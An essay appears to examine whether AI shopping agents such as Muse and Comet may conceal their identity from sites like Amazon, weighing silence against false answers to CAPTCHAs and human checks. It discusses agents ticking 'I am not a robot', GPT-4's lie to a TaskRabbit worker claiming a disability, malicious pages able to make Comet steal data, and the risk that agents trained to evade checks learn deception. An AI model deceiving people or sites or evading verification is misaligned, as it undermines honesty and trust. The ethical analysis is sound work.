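The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) gives a simple defence of hidden agents in *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*. He imagines hiring a human assistant and asking them to buy some things from Amazon. The assistant would buy them, and Amazon wouldn't, and seemingly couldn't, prevent it. Gruber asks how Muse is different, apart from being an AI.

Applied to the shoes, the argument runs:

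1. The customer may buy shoes from this shop.
2. Whatever she may do there herself, she may have a deputy do for her.
3. A deputy doesn't have to announce that he is one.
4. Muse is her deputy.
5. So Muse may buy the shoes without announcing itself.

Civil-liberties groups that sided with Perplexity against Amazon add that little of this is specific to AI. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* points out that screen readers, page translators, price trackers and ad blockers also work automatically for users on pages they have opened. The ACLU was arguing about hacking law, but the point applies here too, because a shop that may block any software it dislikes may also block screen readers.

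An agent arguably also owes its user some discretion. W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft that W3C hasn't endorsed, counts AI systems that act for a person as user agents, which must put her interests above everyone else's and reveal no more about her than necessary. She might reasonably not want a shop to know that she uses an agent, and the draft's duty of honesty covers only what the agent tells its user. But the draft says that an agent can help her make and keep a commitment to a site in return for a service, so it can be loyal to her without deceiving the site.

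### Where the comparison strains

The customer's own permission has limits. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) notes that anyone can look at most of Amazon's pages without an account. To buy something, the customer has to sign in, and she has agreed to conditions that require agents to identify themselves. According to PPC Land, Amazon has acknowledged that those conditions bind its users and not Perplexity. A hidden agent therefore breaks her promise, perhaps without her knowledge. That promise may not matter much when it is in terms that nobody reads, but it matters more once a pop-up has told her about it.

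People can send someone else to buy shoes for them, but not to take their driving test or talk to their matches on a dating site. Even a shoe shop may bar a particular assistant who has caused trouble, and the customer then has to come herself or send someone else. Gruber's "couldn't" is about detection, since Amazon can't see who is typing. A shop may still have the right to make a rule it can't enforce. Gruber partly accepts this. He calls it normal for Amazon to cut off unauthorised software, and suspects that Meta keeps other companies' agents out of Facebook and Instagram.

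An assistant who orders through his employer's account doesn't mention that he is an assistant, and nobody thinks him dishonest. But if a clerk asks whether he is the account holder, he can't say yes. The comparison therefore supports letting an agent stay silent about what it is, but not letting it answer falsely when asked.

It is also unclear how far Muse or Comet is the customer's deputy. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' finding that Comet's assistant can't operate wholly independently. It needs both direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The judges avoided the problem by calling it "a tool, not a person", which EFF quotes with approval. A tool has no reason to identify itself, but Comet's assistant, unlike an ordinary tool, also takes instructions from someone other than its user.

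Nottingham (2026) explains in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* that standards bodies have worked out in the open, over many years, what a browser does for its user and what a site can expect from it. Nobody has done this for AI agents, and they don't have a role that everyone already understands, as a human assistant does. So a user has little assurance that an agent works for her, and a site can't tell what the agent will do with the data it gets.

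Scale makes less difference than it seems to. In Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Mike Masnick objects to treating a request for one user like bulk collection for AI training. He has an AI tool check his articles against their sources, and a site that blocks all automated visits would block that too. He is right about load and speed, because a site can limit the rate of requests without knowing who sends them. Scale does change how much one company learns. A company that arranges a million purchases knows what sells and at what price, while a human assistant remembers what his employer paid for a few things. Gruber expects Amazon to object to this. The complaint is fair against Meta, but hardly against the customer.

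An agent that stores passwords is still comparable to a human assistant, since people give passwords to human assistants too. EFF says that Comet keeps passwords on the user's device. Amazon had already said, in its October 2025 letter, that Perplexity's terms allow it to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Both statements can be true, because Perplexity might not collect everything its terms allow.

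The comparison with a human assistant does fail when copies of an agent share a fault. A con artist who fools a human assistant has fooled one person, but a malicious page that fools one copy of an agent can probably fool all of them. In its letter, Amazon cites reports that attackers could make Comet steal data, and complains that the disguise interferes with managing the risk. If Comet identified itself, Amazon could pause Comet sessions until Perplexity had fixed the fault. Otherwise Amazon has to guess which customers are affected. This is the best reason for an agent to identify itself before anyone asks, and it applies even when the customer is honest.

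### Telling a site what it wants to hear

Some writers defend more than silence. EFF uses the term "adversarial interoperability" for making a product that works with an existing one without its maker's permission. Its examples include third-party printer ink, independent repair shops and Mint, a budgeting service that fought the finance industry and won. EFF argues that such products once let small firms topple dominant ones. The definition requires a lack of permission but not deceit, so an agent that openly shopped at Amazon against Amazon's wishes would qualify.

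EFF's *WEI?*, written against Google's abandoned device-attestation plan, Web Environment Integrity, goes further. It concludes that people should be free to tell a site "what it wants to hear", even when an honest answer would get them turned away. EFF argues that a site that would use the details of your device against you may also refuse to serve you if you withhold them, so only plausible false details protect you.

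Browsers have identified themselves as other browsers for decades. Vivaldi's *Client hints or client lies?* describes how sites broke when this small browser gave its own name, so the company eventually had it identify as Chrome almost everywhere. One Japanese site served content only to Firefox and to browsers that called themselves Chrome or Edge. Chrome once had the same problem. When Nottingham proposed guidance against using other browsers' names, a reply, *Re: User-Agent Guidelines* (2010), said that Chrome had to include the word "Safari" in its user-agent string to work on the real web.

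Vivaldi's false name seems harmless because sites use the name to predict whether their pages will work in the browser. Vivaldi is built on the same code as Chrome, so the prediction is correct even though the name is false.

An agent that passes as a person also sometimes gives the site the result it wants. A shop that only wants to keep out thieves gets that result when it lets in an honest customer's agent. A dating site doesn't, and neither does Amazon, which wants to know whether software is doing the shopping. The precedent therefore covers only some false signals, and an agent at a CAPTCHA usually can't tell why the site wanted the check.

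### Intermediaries that announce themselves

In its statement on Comet, Amazon instead compares the agent to food delivery apps, services that shop at stores for people, and online travel agencies. It says they all operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

Whether this fits depends on what one looks at. A neighbour who picks up your takeaway doesn't announce that he is your intermediary. A delivery app does, because it handles thousands of orders and earns money by standing between the restaurant and the customer. People use Muse like the neighbour, but Meta runs it like the app. Meta therefore owes a shop more openness than a customer who wrote her own script does. (Amazon didn't ask shops' permission for its own Buy for Me.)

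A fuller case against evasion goes like this:

1. A site may set conditions for serving a visitor.
2. A human check asks whether a person is there.
3. The site relies on the answer.
4. An agent that passes the check has answered falsely.
5. It is wrong to give a false answer to someone who is entitled to ask and relies on what you say.

A defender of evasion can deny that a check really asks anything, or that the site is entitled to an answer.

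### Can a click be a lie?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe to be false, with the intention that they believe it.

A statement needs a conventional sign but not necessarily words, so a person can lie by nodding in answer to a question. Someone who fakes a limp or puts on a police uniform may deceive people, but hasn't stated anything and so hasn't lied. An agent that ticks the box beside "I am not a robot" makes a false statement, just as a person can with a nod. An agent that picks out the buses in a picture grid states only which pictures show buses, which is true. One that moves the pointer like an unsteady hand states nothing, like the person faking a limp. All three can lead a site's operator to believe that the visitor is human, so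 the tick may not be much worse than the others, but only the tick is a lie under this definition.

The definition also requires that a person be addressed, so nobody can lie to a robot. But people can lie to each other through machines, for instance by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. A false answer to a CAPTCHA can be a lie in the same way, since someone at the site chose the question and decided what would follow from the answer.

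UK fraud law is similar. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006), a false representation can count even if only a machine receives it, because it would be artificial to treat software differently from, say, a postal system that carries a false letter no human receives. The offence also requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause a loss, so a false tick isn't automatically fraud.

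According to the same notes, offering a credit card is itself a representation that one has authority to use it. Muse makes this representation truthfully. An agent may therefore give a false answer about being a person at the same checkout where it truthfully represents its authority to use the card.

Belief and intention are harder to identify. A model may tick the box without meaning to deceive anyone, and it is doubtful that language models have beliefs in the sense the definition assumes. But a company that builds an agent to tick such boxes knows that the statement is false and that sites rely on it. If nobody planned the behaviour, perhaps nobody lied the first time, but a provider that finds out and doesn't change the agent can no longer say the behaviour was unintended.

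Defenders of the tick have one good reply, which is that it could come to mean "this is an ordinary visit" if the site and the agent provider both accepted that meaning. Similarly, a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" hasn't lied if both understand this to mean that she won't see him. Walmart and Muse's provider might accept the new meaning, since Walmart has agreed to serve Muse, but this is impossible at Amazon, which has told Muse to leave.

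Silence usually isn't a lie, but it can be. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror didn't raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, so if a user knows this and sends an unlabelled agent, her silence partly resembles Meza's. The resemblance is only partial because Meza was in the room when someone asked the question, and most customers have never read Amazon's rule.

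*Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes a broader account of deception, which includes deliberately withholding information if the other person draws a false conclusion and the withholder wanted them to. On this account, an agent that sends an ordinary browser's signals because nobody thought to add a label doesn't deceive anyone. But Perplexity refused on principle to label Comet after Amazon had asked it to, and that is hard to describe as anything but wanting Amazon to draw the wrong conclusion.

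### Unfair conditions

Sending the false user-agent string in EFF's example is like lying to a bartender who has an absurd rule. An unfair condition of entry may sometimes justify a false answer, but the answer is still a lie. In the same way, a lie to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding is still a lie, though most people think it justified.

A shopping agent usually has little justification for evading detection. When Amazon refuses Muse, the customer loses a few minutes, because she can open Amazon and buy the shoes herself. The justification would be stronger if the refusal kept her from something she was owed, such as her own money or a way out of a contract, and she had no honest way to get it.

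Someone also has to decide which conditions are unfair. Perplexity decided that Amazon had no right to discriminate against users' choice of AI, and it stood to gain from deciding so. A provider that allows its agents to lie to unfair sites has an incentive to judge many sites unfair.

### The effects on everyone else

EFF compares checking every visitor to handcuffing every shopper. Handcuffs would reduce shoplifting, but shoplifting is the store's problem, not the shoppers'. This is a fair criticism of sites. But evasion gives sites a reason to add more checks, and most of the people who face those checks have never used an agent.

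In the invented checkout example, people make 99,000 visits and agents make 1,000. If the agents hide, the shop may have to make its detector stricter to keep catching them. If that raises the false positive rate from 1 to 2 percent, the shop stops another 990 people, almost one for every hidden agent. Those people face a CAPTCHA or lose their order for the convenience of the agents' users.

The checks can also get more intrusive. EFF describes an experimental Google service, reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, that uses a phone's security hardware to report what software the phone is running. Businesses could use it to turn away people whose phones run independent versions of Android, which many choose for privacy. EFF says Google is doing this to lock in its users and doesn't mention hidden agents as a cause. Still, a site that has no other way to tell agents from people would be likely to use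 the service.

Agents that don't declare themselves also make fraud harder to catch. Suppose a shop's detector flags 1,000 automated visits, 900 by honest customers' agents and 100 by thieves testing cards. Refusing them all would lose the shop many honest orders. If 800 of the honest agents declared themselves and none of the thieves did, the shop could handle those 800 separately, and the thieves' share of the remaining visits would rise from a tenth to half.

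Evading detection also means a loss of accountability. Amazon complains in its letter that it had to trace Comet's activity and build a block twice. An intermediary that the shop doesn't know about can cause problems for the customer too. The letter describes Buy with Pro, a Perplexity service that in 2024 ordered from Amazon through a few accounts that Perplexity managed. Customers risked having trouble returning what they bought, because the orders weren't in their own accounts.

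An agent that learns to deceive shops may go on to deceive its user, but this is conjecture. If a developer rewards an agent for getting past checks, the agent might learn that concealment works in general, or it might conceal things only at checks. GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker isn't enough to settle this, because it was a single lie in a trial that didn't test whether deception in one situation leads to deception in others.

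### The danger of compulsory labels

If every agent had to declare itself, a dominant site could shut out all its rivals' agents at once. EFF points out in its brief that Amazon's assistant at the time, Rufus, covered only products sold on Amazon and didn't compare prices elsewhere. Perplexity's Comet could compare them, but would be much less useful without access to Amazon, the world's largest seller. EFF also cites an estimate that restrictions on airfare-comparison services cost travellers $7.3 billion a year, with fares sometimes more than 20 percent higher. EFF was arguing for Perplexity, and the estimate concerns airlines and comparison sites rather than agents. The estimate is still a reason to take the danger seriously, since agents could make comparing prices much easier.

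But some companies that aren't dominant also want to refuse agents. PPC Land reports that a group representing The New York Times, The Guardian, NPR and many other publishers backed Amazon in court. These publishers depend on advertising and subscriptions, and a rule that forced every site to admit every agent could hurt a struggling newspaper more than it hurt Amazon.

Labels can also expose users. The label of an agent designed for blind people would reveal the user's disability to every site the agent visited. EFF notes that some sites already use the details of a visitor's browser and device to work out whether they can charge her more, and an agent's label would give them one more detail to use. Under W3C's draft, an agent shouldn't reveal such things without a good reason.

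Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* suggests a truce in which agents disclose themselves and honour stores' policies, and users opt in to clear data contracts. This would require a lot of agent providers, who would give up their only leverage while stores could still adopt policies that refused every agent. A duty to disclose is much fairer when it comes with a limit on refusals, as it does for payment services in Europe.

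A duty not to answer falsely doesn't depend on such a bargain, because someone who thinks a question unfair can decline to answer and leave. So while sites remain free to refuse any agent, it is defensible for an agent to stay silent where a site hasn't asked, but it needs a special reason to answer falsely.

### Five cases

Nobody quoted above has ruled on all of these cases, so the table shows how far each side's arguments would reach.

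| Case | For hidden agents | Against evasion | Honest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blind user meets a CAPTCHA | The agent solves it | The agent solves it while she is present; otherwise it hands over the check | A route without a puzzle, or a sighted helper |
| A subscription is hard to cancel | Answering falsely | Non-disclosure, and handing over any check | A notice sent openly in her name |
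| Concert tickets are scarce | Non-disclosure, with one place in the queue | Handing over the check | An alert when sales open, or a draw |
| A bank refuses agents | Working around the refusal to read her own data | Declaring itself, with the bank's permission | Statements she downloads herself |
| A journalist compares prices | Disguising its signals | Non-disclosure; disguise only as a last resort | Volunteers who share what they see |

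If a blind user is at her computer and asks her agent which pictures show buses, the two sides barely disagree. The test is meant to check whether a person is there, and one is. The test wrongly relies on sight, which the agent supplies, much as a screen reader does. If the agent shops for her overnight, it is in the same position as anyone else's agent, because she is no longer there. Agents that falsely claim a disability, as GPT-4 did, would hurt her most, since sites might stop believing people who really have one. She shouldn't need an agent to get past the test, because the shop could let her confirm the order by email or phone, or accept a token.

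An agent rarely needs to lie to cancel a subscription, though this is the best case for a false answer. The user has a right to leave, the obstacles exist only to wear her down, and a lie would harm almost nobody outside the company. But the agent can click through six pages of special offers without disclosing anything or deceiving anyone. If the company asks in a chat window whether it is speaking to the account holder, the agent can reply that it is acting for her and ask for written confirmation of the cancellation. If the company refuses to deal with an agent, she can send the notice herself and keep a copy. A false answer could also hurt her, because the company might later dispute that she was the one who cancelled.

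In the ticket case, evasion directly harms other fans. Suppose 10,000 people want 1,000 tickets, one each, and everyone has a one in ten chance. If 1,000 of them send agents that always get to the front first, those 1,000 get every ticket and the other 9,000 get nothing. If all 10,000 then send agents, everyone is back to one in ten and has an agent to pay for. The argument from the human assistant can support letting an agent wait in the ordinary queue, as a friend could, but not letting it push in. If the queue has a human check, an agent that passes by posing as a person takes a ticket from someone who answered honestly. A draw would remove the advantage of speed, provided each person could enter only once.

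**The bank.** A customer has a stronger claim to her own money and records than she has on any shop, and services such as Mint are a precedent for helping her even when the bank objects. But she could also lose far more from a mistake, and an agent that imitates her perfectly makes it harder for the bank to notice a thief who does the same. The case for working around the bank's refusal is most plausible when the agent only collects her transactions for a budget, and very weak when it can move her savings. For the budget, she can usually download her statements and give them to the agent, so it doesn't have to sign in.

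A journalist's investigation may depend on concealment, because a site that knew who was looking could change what it showed. EFF's brief describes two studies that a labelled agent would have ruined. ProPublica used software to simulate an Amazon customer without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers studying Airbnb used automated browsers to send hosts inquiries from guests who were identical except for their names. Hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names.

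Both studies involved disguise, and the Airbnb study also took up the time of hosts who thought the inquiries were real. The justification is that the public learned something it could hardly have learned otherwise, and that the researchers published what they had done, so others could hold them to account. Disguise may be unnecessary when real customers can help. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) notes that journalists' tools often rely on users who volunteer access to their own accounts. A shopper who sends an agent to find the cheapest running shoes can't use the journalist's defence, because she could look up the prices herself and won't publish anything.
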